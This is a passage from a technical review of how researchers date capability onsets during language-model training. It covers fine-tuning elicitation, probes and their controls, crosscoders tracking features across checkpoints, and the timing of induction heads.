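| Step 738,000 | 0.264 | 0.021 |
| Final | 0.290 | −0.005 |

In Sun and Dredze's averages for the tasks that matter here, the gains from fine-tuning roughly double between steps 18,000 and 342,000 and then level off, although the paper says at one point that earlier checkpoints gain more. The averages are only a rough index because they combine accuracy with a word-overlap score for generated text. They also date the ability very imprecisely. If elicited onset were defined as a gain of 0.2, it could fall anywhere in the 324,000 steps between those two checkpoints.

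### Using fine-tuning to forecast a later onset

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to use this kind of gap to make forecasts. They used checkpoints of the 3, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, a family of open language models. Their four benchmarks were MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical).

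They dated each onset by the model's pretraining loss instead of its training step, because models of different sizes performed similarly when their losses were equal. For a checkpoint with loss L, they modelled the benchmark score as

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B.

The score stays at a floor of B until the loss falls to E, the onset, and then rises at a rate set by A. Because loss falls during training, a higher E means an earlier onset. Fine-tuning raised E on these tasks, and using more examples raised it further.

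The relation between the onset and the number of fine-tuning examples, D, was regular enough to fit with a second formula:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants estimated from the data. To make a forecast, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints on different amounts of data and fitted the two formulas together. They then set D to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt. The resulting E is the loss at which few-shot prompting should begin to work without any fine-tuning. Nearly all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were still short of that point. Three had technically passed it on GSM8K, but they scored below 3 per cent. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models then showed where the onset really was.

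| Benchmark | Error of the forecast, in loss | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 times ahead |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3 times ahead |

All four errors are within 0.1, the limit the researchers had set for success. But the forecasts depended heavily on having checkpoints close to the onset. Without the last 3-billion-parameter checkpoint, the error for CommonsenseQA rose from 0.003 to 0.985. For MMLU, the method still worked with two checkpoints removed but failed with three removed. The tests also used models whose results already existed. The researchers made one forecast that they could not check. Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a hard programming benchmark, and the researchers predicted that the onset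 would come at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion.

On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the researchers still saw the bend in the curve when they used a continuous measure based on log-probability, so the bend is not just a product of scoring by accuracy.

### Does fine-tuning reveal the skill or teach it?

Fine-tuning is training, so a model that succeeds after seeing thousands of solved problems may have learned the task from them. The elicited onset would then mark when the model became able to learn the task quickly, and the flat few-shot score would have been correct in showing that it could not yet do the task. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning reveals the ability or teaches it.

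In their own results, the onset kept moving earlier as they added fine-tuning data, and with the full CoLA training set it came before the earliest checkpoint they examined. This favours the teaching view, because if fine-tuning merely removed an obstacle, such as an unfamiliar format, the onset should stop moving once the model had seen enough examples to get past it. The date depends so much on how much extra training the researcher supplies that it is hard to treat as a fact about the original checkpoint.

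Giving the same fine-tuning to an untrained network, or to a checkpoint too early to have the skill, shows how much the fine-tuning teaches by itself. Neither language-model study reports doing this with an untrained network, but the step 1,000 checkpoint of OLMo-1B is close to untrained. Its average gain from fine-tuning was 0.062, about a fifth of the gain at the end of pretraining. The fine-tuning examples were the same, so pretraining after step 1,000 must have contributed a good deal.

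Pretraining could have given the model vocabulary, grammar and general features that make sentence inference quick to learn, without teaching it sentence inference itself. Similarly, a French speaker will learn Italian faster than someone who speaks only English, even if she knew no Italian before the course. The early-checkpoint control rules out the idea that fine-tuning did everything, but it can't distinguish a hidden skill from this kind of preparation.

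The fewer examples a model is fine-tuned on, the less it can learn from them. Sun and Dredze used 6,000 examples for each task, which is enough to teach a good deal. Some of Snell and colleagues' smaller sets had a few hundred examples and still moved the onset, which is better evidence for a hidden ability. Even a small set can teach shortcuts, however. On GSM8K, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6 per cent. Fine-tuning on the same questions with shuffled answers would help to measure such effects, since it would teach the format and the common answers but not the skill.

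A related control is to limit how much of the model can change. Snell and colleagues tried LoRA, which restricts the change to each weight matrix to a simple form. In the most restrictive version, changing a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 entries takes 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. On MMLU this moved the onset about as far as full fine-tuning did. That suggests the required change is simple, but the model still saw all the training examples, so the change may still have taught it something.

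Methods that didn't change the weights barely moved the MMLU onset. The researchers compared prompts with no solved examples and with five, and trained a short sequence of vectors to place before the question. They note that hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt might do more. In the image model, by contrast, a stronger prompt was enough.

**Transfer to items not trained on.** Both studies tested their fine-tuned models on new questions, so the models can't have simply memorised the answers, but they could have learned a general method from the training questions. A harder test uses a different dataset that calls for the same ability. Sun and Dredze found that fine-tuning OLMo-1B on MNLI improved its scores on other inference datasets, while fine-tuning it on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs for detecting paraphrases, made it worse on other paraphrase datasets. A general inference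 ability would produce the MNLI result whether the model had it before fine-tuning or gained it from fine-tuning. The model fine-tuned on PAWS seems to have learned something specific to that dataset.

Gains from fine-tuning are stronger evidence of hidden ability on MMLU than on GSM8K. Fine-tuning on MMLU history questions can't supply a chemical fact needed for a different question, so a correct answer there probably draws on knowledge from pretraining. GSM8K mostly requires a procedure for breaking a problem into steps, which solved examples can teach directly. One could test this directly by fine-tuning a model on some MMLU subjects and scoring it only on others.

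### Which onset counts as having the capability?

These disputes depend partly on what it means for a model to be able to do something. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives a philosophical account of this. It identifies a language model with its architecture and weights, and treats the prompt and the sampling method as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone has to tell a genuine vase from a forgery.

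They begin with the view, which they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under some background conditions. This view allows for failures under a bad prompt, but it also counts successes that have nothing to do with the task. For example, if a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

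Harding and Sharadin therefore say that a model can do a task if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. By "trying" they mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at the task, and they don't assume that the model has intentions. One way to check for trying is to change the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model that follows the instruction to output 57 fails the first check because its answer doesn't change.

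Outputs that fail such checks don't count as evidence against the ability either. The final OLMo-1B checkpoint scored zero on MNLI when it wrote its own answers, but some of those answers may not have been attempts to choose a label. On this account, any that weren't attempts should be set aside, although Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when few attempts remain.

The account gives no special status to the standard prompt. It would date a capability to the first checkpoint at which some prompt reliably produces success that isn't a coincidence. For the image model, that is about step 6,000 rather than step 8,000, provided the outputs pass checks of this kind. An edit to h arguably isn't a background condition, since it alters a vector inside the network. The date doesn't depend on this, because exaggerated prompts change only the input and work from about the same step.

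Fine-tuning is different because it changes the weights. If a model is its architecture and weights, the fine-tuned checkpoint is a new model, and its success doesn't by itself show that the old one had the capability. Harding and Sharadin regard where to draw a model's boundaries as largely a matter of convention, so a researcher could choose to count what a checkpoint can do after a fixed amount of fine-tuning among its capabilities. That would be a useful measure, but the researcher would have to state the amount of fine-tuning as part of the claim.

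A probe onset would normally count only for an ability defined by what happens inside the model, such as representing a particular property of the input. Harding and Sharadin allow internal criteria of success for such abilities.

Their definition requires only one suitable set of conditions, and nobody can try every prompt. Even a well-measured elicited onset therefore shows only that the capability appeared by that step, and a better prompt could still give an earlier date.

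## Probes and learned features across checkpoints

A probe works on a model's activations and ignores its answers, so it doesn't depend on finding the right prompt. For example, a language model has to detect that "keys" is plural to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tested 32 checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on openings like this one. By step 512, a probe on the final activations could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, but the model favoured the correct verb form no more often than chance.

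On this evidence, the probe onset came before the behavioural onset. What that order means depends on how the researchers fitted the probe and what they compared it with.

### From activations to a date

Researchers usually obtain a probe onset in six steps.

1. They collect items whose labels they already know, such as sentence openings with singular and plural subjects.
2. They run every item through every checkpoint and record the activations at a chosen layer and token position.
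3. They divide the items into groups, keeping similar items together.
4. At each checkpoint, they fit a probe on all the groups but one and score it on the remaining group, then repeat this until every group has served as the test.
5. They run their controls on the same items.
6. They date the onset to the first checkpoint at which the probe beats the controls by a stated margin.

If "keys" appears in both the training and the test items, a probe can identify the word and reproduce its label. To prevent this, He and colleagues put openings with the same noun in the same group, so the probe could succeed only if the activations for different plural nouns had something in common.

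The margin matters because probe scores, like behavioural ones, vary by chance. With 32 checkpoints and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each, one or two would pass by luck. He and colleagues guarded against this in a related test, which probed the weights for each word in the model's output matrix. They counted a category, such as nouns for animals, as readable once accuracy had been at least 55 per cent, and at least 5 points above the untrained network's, for three checkpoints in a row. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, all 35 categories met this standard by step 1,000.

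### Refitting the probe or freezing it

The procedure above fits a new probe at every checkpoint, so it tests whether the information is there in any form that this kind of probe can use. Another option is to fit one probe, often at the final checkpoint, and apply it unchanged to the others. This tests whether the information is there in the same form as at the checkpoint where the probe was fitted.

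Suppose a network has two activations. At step 1,000, the first is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the second is unrelated to number. By step 5,000, they have swapped roles. A probe refitted at each step scores 100 per cent at both. A probe trained at step 5,000 and applied unchanged to step 1,000 scores 50 per cent. Refitting therefore dates the information to step 1,000 or earlier, while freezing the probe gives a later date. Both dates are valid, because the frozen probe detects number only when it is encoded as it is at step 5,000.

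Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed thousands of features through the training of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. For most features, the direction before about step 1,000 was nearly at right angles to the direction soon after that step. The directions then rotated more slowly, and at the end of training they still resembled those from soon after step 1,000. A frozen probe from the final checkpoint could therefore miss information that was readable before step 1,000.

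A clear advantage of freezing the probe is that it is never trained on labelled examples from the earlier checkpoints, so it cannot memorise them. Freezing suits the question of when the finished model's way of representing something took shape. Refitting is better for the broader question of when the information first became readable, but it requires controls at every checkpoint.

### The model's output as another reader

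A language model's output layer is also linear. It multiplies the final activation vector h by a row of weights for each word, so the score for "are" minus the score for "is" equals h·(w_are − w_is), where w_are and w_is are the rows for those words. Training on text sets the direction w_are − w_is, whereas the researcher fits a probe's direction to the labels. If h separates singular from plural subjects along some other direction, the probe will succeed while the model's answers stay at chance.

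He and colleagues call the matrix of these rows the readout. To test whether it lagged behind the activations, they combined the activations from one checkpoint with the readout from another. For ordinary next-word prediction, the readout did lag. Giving the 1-billion-parameter model at step 256 the readout from step 1,000 lowered its loss by 1.50 nats, the unit of loss when calculated with natural logarithms.

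A late readout explains less of the agreement result. None of the other intermediate readouts could extract the subject's number from the 6.9-billion-parameter model's activations at step 512, so the activations probably had to change as well. In the 1-billion-parameter model at step 1,000, the final readout raised accuracy from 80.0 to 92.5 per cent, but accuracy fell to 56.6 per cent when the researchers rotated the final readout to match the step 1,000 readout's orientation as closely as possible.

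They also trained three models of 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the readout learned. They compared what a probe could predict about how common the next word would be with what the model's output showed. The slower the readout learned, the larger the gap between the two early in training. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal and faster rates and by step 2,048 at the slower one, and the final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats. There was only one run at each rate, and the readout makes up about 42 per cent of such a small model, against about 10 per cent of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Still, a lag between probe and behaviour early in training may partly reflect how quickly the readout learns.

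### What each control removes

A probe's score depends on both what the network has learned and what the probe itself can learn. Different controls remove different parts of the probe's contribution.

| Control | What it removes |
|---|---|
| The same probe on an untrained network | Anything readable from the architecture and the input before learning |
| Predictions from class frequencies | Success from guessing common labels |
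| A probe on the raw input | Anything the probe can work out without the network |
| Random or shuffled labels | Success from memorising or fitting noise |

The best-known version of the random-label control comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech, using 45 labels. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same every time the word occurred. Because these labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe has to memorise which label goes with which word. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

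| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 per cent on the real task, compared with 97.2 per cent for the linear probe, but it was far better at memorising. Its score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

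Selectivity also changed which of ELMo's layers looked better. Linear probes on the first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than those on the second but 5.4 points less selective, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify in the first layer. Similarly, a probe's accuracy on parts of speech might rise between checkpoints because the network has made words easier to identify, without having learned any more grammar.

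Selectivity is an imperfect correction, however. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. As *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out, this makes the control a test of pure memorisation, unlike the real task. In the experiments in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially on a random model, so it depends on the network as well as the probe. If control accuracy changes during training, selectivity can change even when the real property remains equally readable. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which reflects both how accurate the probe is and how hard it was to fit.

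The most useful control often tests for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes separated internal states that led to success from those that led to failure. Because success rates varied with a state's position, a probe could have done well by recognising position alone. One control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

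Controls of this kind cannot show that the network uses the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that probes could recover properties a model did not need for its training task, even when those properties were only random noise in the data. For instance, a language model might track whether a verb's object is plural because that helps it choose pronouns later. A probe for the object's number would then have a genuine onset, but that date would not be evidence of when the model learned to make verbs agree with their subjects.

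### RoBERTa through a million updates

In an early study, *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) applied such tests throughout a long training run. They retrained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, for a million updates and saved about 62 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps and more near the start. They called all their tests probes, but only one of the five sets of tests used classifiers trained on the activations, to label such things as parts of speech and named entities. The other four tested the model's own predictions, so their dates are behavioural onsets.

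The classifiers made 97 per cent of their total improvement in the first 20 per cent of RoBERTa's training. Scores on tests of factual and common-sense knowledge mostly took more than half of training to reach 97 per cent of their best values. RoBERTa never learned many of the reasoning tasks.

Grammar seems to come before facts in this model, at least as these tests measure them. Part of this contrast might come from the methods, because a classifier learns from human-labelled examples, while a factual question requires the model to produce the right word unaided. But the model also did well early on several grammar tests from BLiMP, which need no classifier. On irregular verb forms and subject–verb agreement, for example, it reached the 97 per cent mark at least as fast as the classifiers did.

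Dating progress by a percentage of the best score works badly when a model never learns the task. One reasoning test asked whether statements such as "chickens have horns" are always, sometimes or never true. The untrained network got the best score, so the rule would date the ability to step 0. Like Lam-Muir's 95 per cent rule, the 97 per cent mark also dates the end of learning, so it could miss a brief gap between probe and output at the start of learning.

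### Plans in a Sokoban-playing agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to study an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so looking ahead helps. The agent learned by trial and error and had no built-in component for simulating the results of its moves. It performed three rounds of internal computation before each move.

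The researchers trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction had five possible labels, the four directions and "never". Because "never" was the right label for many squares, they scored the probes by macro F1, which gives all five labels equal weight. The main probes received only the 32 activations at the square's position, but they did far better than probes that received the raw board.

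These activations influenced the finished agent's behaviour. In puzzles designed with a short and a long route, the researchers added the probes' directions to the activations to steer the agent onto the long route. At the third layer, this worked 98.8 per cent of the time for the agent's own path and 80.6 per cent for the path of a box. Random directions of similar size worked 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of the time, respectively.

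To see when this developed, Bush and colleagues examined a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training, and trained new probes at each one. They also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a puzzle, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation, and counted how many more of 1,000 puzzles it solved as a result. An agent that plans should be able to use the extra time. The probes' performance was strongly correlated with the number of extra puzzles solved, and the agent benefited reliably from waiting only once the probes could read its plans well.

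This is good evidence that the two developed together, but it doesn't establish which came first. The analysis plotted the measures against each other instead of dating each by a threshold, and any two abilities that improve during training are likely to be correlated. The labels also came from the agent's own later moves, so the probe scores might have risen partly because its play became more regular and therefore easier to predict. Repeating the finished agent's steering experiments on intermediate checkpoints would show more directly when its play came to depend on these plans.

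### Lam-Muir's two versions of the same task

Lam-Muir trained two models with the same architecture on relational questions about the same invented world. One received the questions as symbolic codes and the other as English-like sentences with nested possessives. Each training stage included chains of relations up to a certain length. Each model moved to the next stage, which added longer chains, once it passed 95 per cent on held-out questions of the current maximum length. The table gives the number of epochs, or passes through the training questions, that each stage took.

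| Relations in the chain | Symbolic version | Verbal version |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 70 | 13,055 |
| Four | 6 | 8 |
| Five | 1,099 | At least 6,400, unfinished |

Learning chains of three relations took about 186 times as many epochs in the verbal version. The versions differ in vocabulary, grammar, word order and length, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the slowdown.

In the verbal version, the model never got more than 3 of 40 held-out four-relation questions right during the 13,055 epochs, and it ended that stage with none right. These low scores are unsurprising, because its training didn't include four-relation questions until the next stage, when it mastered them in 8 epochs. The long stage may have built something that made longer chains easy, or the model may have learned quickly once it saw some examples. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these explanations, as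 Lam-Muir acknowledges.

For the questions that each model still got wrong, the first four rows below compare his probe's accuracy with its baselines, as proportions correct.

| | Verbal | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.056 | 0.102 |
| Class-frequency baseline | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| Untrained network | 0.025 | 0.046 |
| Uniform guessing | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Answers predicted correctly at least once, out of 40 | 16 | 21 |

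The symbolic result is more convincing because its score is more than twice that of either the untrained network or the frequency baseline, and none of 1,000 repetitions with shuffled labels reached it. At a second position, where the model reads out its answer, the score was only 0.062.

In the verbal version, the probe beat the frequency baseline by 0.8 percentage points. Its p-value of 0.013 comes from comparing it with shuffled labels, which averaged 0.029, not with the baseline. Lam-Muir had also withdrawn an earlier verbal result because the experiment ran while an instruction to halt was in force. The experiment was then rebuilt with new questions.

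Both effects are weak, and neither is evidence that the model has already computed the answer. Even the better probe is wrong about nine times in ten, and many of the possible answers contribute nothing to its score. Both effects also come from a single-author preprint, with one small model for each version.

### When answered questions leave the sample

Lam-Muir concluded that his design could not produce a meaningful curve of the probe's score over the 13,055 epochs. A question qualified for the probe only while the model had not answered it correctly, so questions left the sample as the model learned them. He calls this "selection coupled to the measurand", where the measurand is the quantity being measured. Because of it, a rising curve would not be good evidence that the model was making progress while its answers were still wrong.

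An invented example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose there are 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. At every checkpoint, a probe can read the answer to 30 per cent of the easy questions and 6 per cent of the hard ones, while the model gradually learns to answer the easy ones.

| Checkpoint | Easy questions still unanswered | Hard questions still unanswered | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
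| 1 | 100 | 100 | 18 per cent |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 10 per cent |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 6 per cent |

The curve falls by two-thirds although the answers are exactly as readable as before, and it can fall even when they become more readable. If the rates at the second checkpoint rose to 40 per cent for easy questions and 10 per cent for hard ones, the probe would find 8 of the 20 easy answers and 10 of the 100 hard ones. That is an accuracy of 15 per cent, still below the 18 per cent at the first checkpoint.

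Following the same unanswered questions from one checkpoint to the next would avoid this. Lam-Muir required at least two questions for each of the 40 answers, but he could not find such a set for even two neighbouring checkpoints. The largest set that qualified at both had 84 questions and did not cover all the answers. No question qualified throughout the stage. He had decided in advance not to smooth the curve or relax the requirements, because that would have produced a number without solving the problem.

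He and colleagues avoided this difficulty by probing the same agreement sentences at every checkpoint, whatever the model answered. That would also have given Lam-Muir a stable sample, but he was studying the questions the model couldn't answer, and as the model learned, the curve would increasingly have reflected questions it could already answer.

### Crosscoders

A probe can detect only properties that researchers have chosen to label. Crosscoders instead learn a large dictionary of features from the activations without labels, and researchers then interpret each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

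They extend an earlier tool, the sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Training a separate autoencoder at every checkpoint would produce a separate dictionary each time, with no simple way to match the features. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints together. For token x, with activations a_c(x) at checkpoint c, it calculates

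f(x) = σ(Σ_c E_c a_c(x) + b)

and reconstructs each checkpoint's activations as

â_c(x) = D_c f(x) + d_c.

The matrices E_c and D_c and the offsets b and d_c are learned. The function σ sets most entries of f(x) to zero, so only a few features are active on any token. All the checkpoints share the feature strengths f(x), but each checkpoint has its own direction for each feature, a column of D_c. Training reduces the reconstruction error and penalises the use of many features. If a feature contributes nothing at some checkpoint, the penalty pushes the length of its direction there towards zero. Plotting that length across checkpoints therefore shows how the feature grows and declines.

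Because the direction can differ at every checkpoint, this method resembles a refitted probe more than a frozen one. But later checkpoints help determine when a feature counts as active, so the early part of its curve measures how far the network already shares a pattern that the whole training run helped define. Ge and colleagues checked the method by training ordinary probes for each feature at each checkpoint. The probes generally had lower error when a feature's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.867 between length and error.

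Ge and colleagues applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of the Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, including all 20 available before step 10,000. Some features were present in the random starting weights. These weakened sharply and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the models' loss fell quickly, mainly because they were learning how often words and pairs of words occur.

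More complicated features tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.309. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. An induction head uses its parts in the same order. The simplified model of Bietti and colleagues, however, learned its second layer's attention first.

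A general turning point near step 1,000 doesn't conflict with the probe that could identify a subject's number by step 512. That probe used the final activations and needed only one direction that separated two labels, whereas the crosscoders used a middle layer and had to find features that helped reconstruct all its activity.

### When features begin to matter for performance

A feature can exist for some time before it affects the answers to a particular task. Ge and colleagues estimated each feature's effect on agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where a phrase separates the subject from its verb. In the 160-million-parameter model, features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that mark the intervening phrase, or where it ends, appeared later, and each of three such features was the largest contributor at a different stage. They checked the estimates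 by ablation. At checkpoints throughout training, removing a few tens of the most important features disrupted performance, and keeping only those features restored it.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, made the timing of these effects their main subject. For each sentence, they measured the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one. A feature's indirect effect, IE, is the amount by which removing it would raise this difference, so a positive value means that the feature was helping. They estimated these effects from gradients instead of removing each feature in turn, and they note that such estimates do not strictly guarantee a causal relationship. They then calculated how a feature's importance was distributed across checkpoints:

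RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|,

where k runs over the checkpoints being compared. A feature with effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 at three checkpoints gets shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The shares don't reveal how large the effects were, or whether the feature helped or harmed the answer, so researchers have to read them alongside the original effects.

In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy on agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens (roughly step 64) to above 90 per cent at 4 billion (roughly step 2,000). Accuracy then stayed about the same until the end of training, but the features behind it changed. The table gives the shares for three of these features.

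| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word or word-part "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues found a general shift from features for particular words and parts of words towards features for grammatical categories. They interpreted the features by hand, which is partly subjective, and early features were often hard to interpret. Each comparison used only three checkpoints, so a feature listed in the table as first mattering at the end of training could have become important at any point after 4 billion tokens.

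Similar changes appeared in BLOOM, a multilingual model. Its accuracy on agreement was about the same after 55 billion tokens as after 341 billion, but by the later checkpoint more of the most important features were shared between languages, especially English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of the features that Hindi did share responded to punctuation or brackets.

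## When attention patterns form

An attention pattern shows which tokens a head draws on, so it gives more direct evidence than a probe score of how a network uses its input. To find when a pattern forms, researchers first have to turn it into a number they can compare across checkpoints.

### Scoring an induction head

The usual test text for an induction head is a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. If B followed A the first time, the head should attend to B when A appears again. Because the tokens are random, the model can't have learned from its training text that B tends to follow A.

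Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked each head with a prefix-matching score, the average share of attention that the head gives to the token it should attend to. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use 50 random tokens, r_1 to r_50, and then the same 50 again. Their version of the score is in effect

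score = (1/50) · Σ_i a(r′_i → r_{i+1}),

where r′_i is the second copy of token i, and a(r′_i → r_{i+1}) is the weight that the head gives to r_{i+1} while processing that copy. They average the result over 1,000 sequences. A perfect induction head scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the 51 to 100 tokens available to it scores about 0.014.

The same approach works for any pattern with a known target, such as the attention between grammatically related words that Chen and colleagues tracked in BERT. But Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by copying as well as attention, so its output must also raise the score of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads matched prefixes well but lowered that token's score. A date based on attention alone could therefore be the date when one of these heads formed, rather than an induction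 head.

### Several changes in one window

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through one training run each. The small ones had one to six layers. Some had only attention layers, while others also had the usual feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. These small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, with 200 evenly spaced checkpoints. The larger ones had 13 million to 13 billion parameters and about 15 checkpoints each, with the step number roughly doubling each time.

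The researchers defined in-context learning broadly, as the use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured it by comparing two positions in a passage:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token.

A model that uses its context well has a lower loss at the 500th token than at the 50th, so the score is negative. In models with at least two layers, the size of the score grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Elsewhere, the paper gives the window for the small models as about 1 to 3 billion tokens. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

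Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss also fell visibly faster then, producing a bump in the loss curve. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed none of these changes.

Predictions for individual words also fitted the explanation. On the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, a model became better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the passage, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would cause both changes.

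### Why a shared window gives no order

For most of the larger models, the checkpoints are too far apart to show which change came first. The four smallest of these models have checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside the window. If the heads and the in-context learning both appear between the first two checkpoints, either could have come first by up to 2.1 billion tokens. The small models have enough checkpoints to compare the timing more closely, but the paper's argument rests on the shared window, not a measured lag.

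Even knowing the exact order of events wouldn't establish a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model may first learn to combine the work of different layers during this window, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together. They found no scheduled change in training that matched the window, but in the small models the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, inside the window of 1 to 3 billion. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* calls the match between the heads and the change in loss an "interesting coincidence".

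To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head compares a vector from the current token, called a query, with a vector from each available token, called a key. In the "smeared key" design, each head can blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new k_j = σ(α)·k_j + (1 − σ(α))·k_{j−1}.

The head learns a number α, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is close to 0, the key at B's position is almost entirely the key for A, the token before it. A later A can then attend to B directly, without using a head in a lower layer.

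With smeared keys, even a one-layer model went through the transition, and a two-layer model did so earlier than the matching ordinary model. The induction heads and in-context learning moved together, so their timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The one-layer result also shows that a model can go through the transition without combining attention layers. But smeared keys could help with any calculation that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the researchers tried them only in models with one or two layers.

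The paper's direct causal evidence comes from ablation. In the small models without feed-forward layers, almost all the in-context learning depended on induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. The researchers consider the evidence only suggestive for small models with feed-forward layers. In one of them, removing a particular induction head had the opposite effect on the in-context learning score. They had no ablations for the larger models, so the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models was only correlational.

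Some in-context learning can also come before induction heads. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers trained on sequences in which each token depends only on the previous one. The models first based their predictions on how often each token had appeared in the sequence, then switched rapidly to using pairs of tokens, as an induction head does. The paper found evidence that the simpler method delayed the better one. *Beyond Induction Heads* found several phases, each with its own mechanism, in a task where models had to infer a rule from examples.

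### What changed for few-shot learning

The term "in-context learning" often refers more narrowly to the ability to do a task after seeing a few solved examples in the prompt. Many researchers came to regard induction heads as the main mechanism for this ability too, although the 2022 score compares losses at two positions and doesn't measure few-shot accuracy.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task shown by the examples in a prompt, such as capitalising a word. To find function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced the head's output with its saved average, and measured how much the score for the correct answer rose. This function-vector score measures a head's effect on the model's output, while the induction score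 measures where the head attends.

"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" examines 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and compares the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score with the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. In seven models, no head was in both groups. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing the top induction heads could therefore also remove heads that represent the task.

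To control for this, the researchers removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had similar effects.

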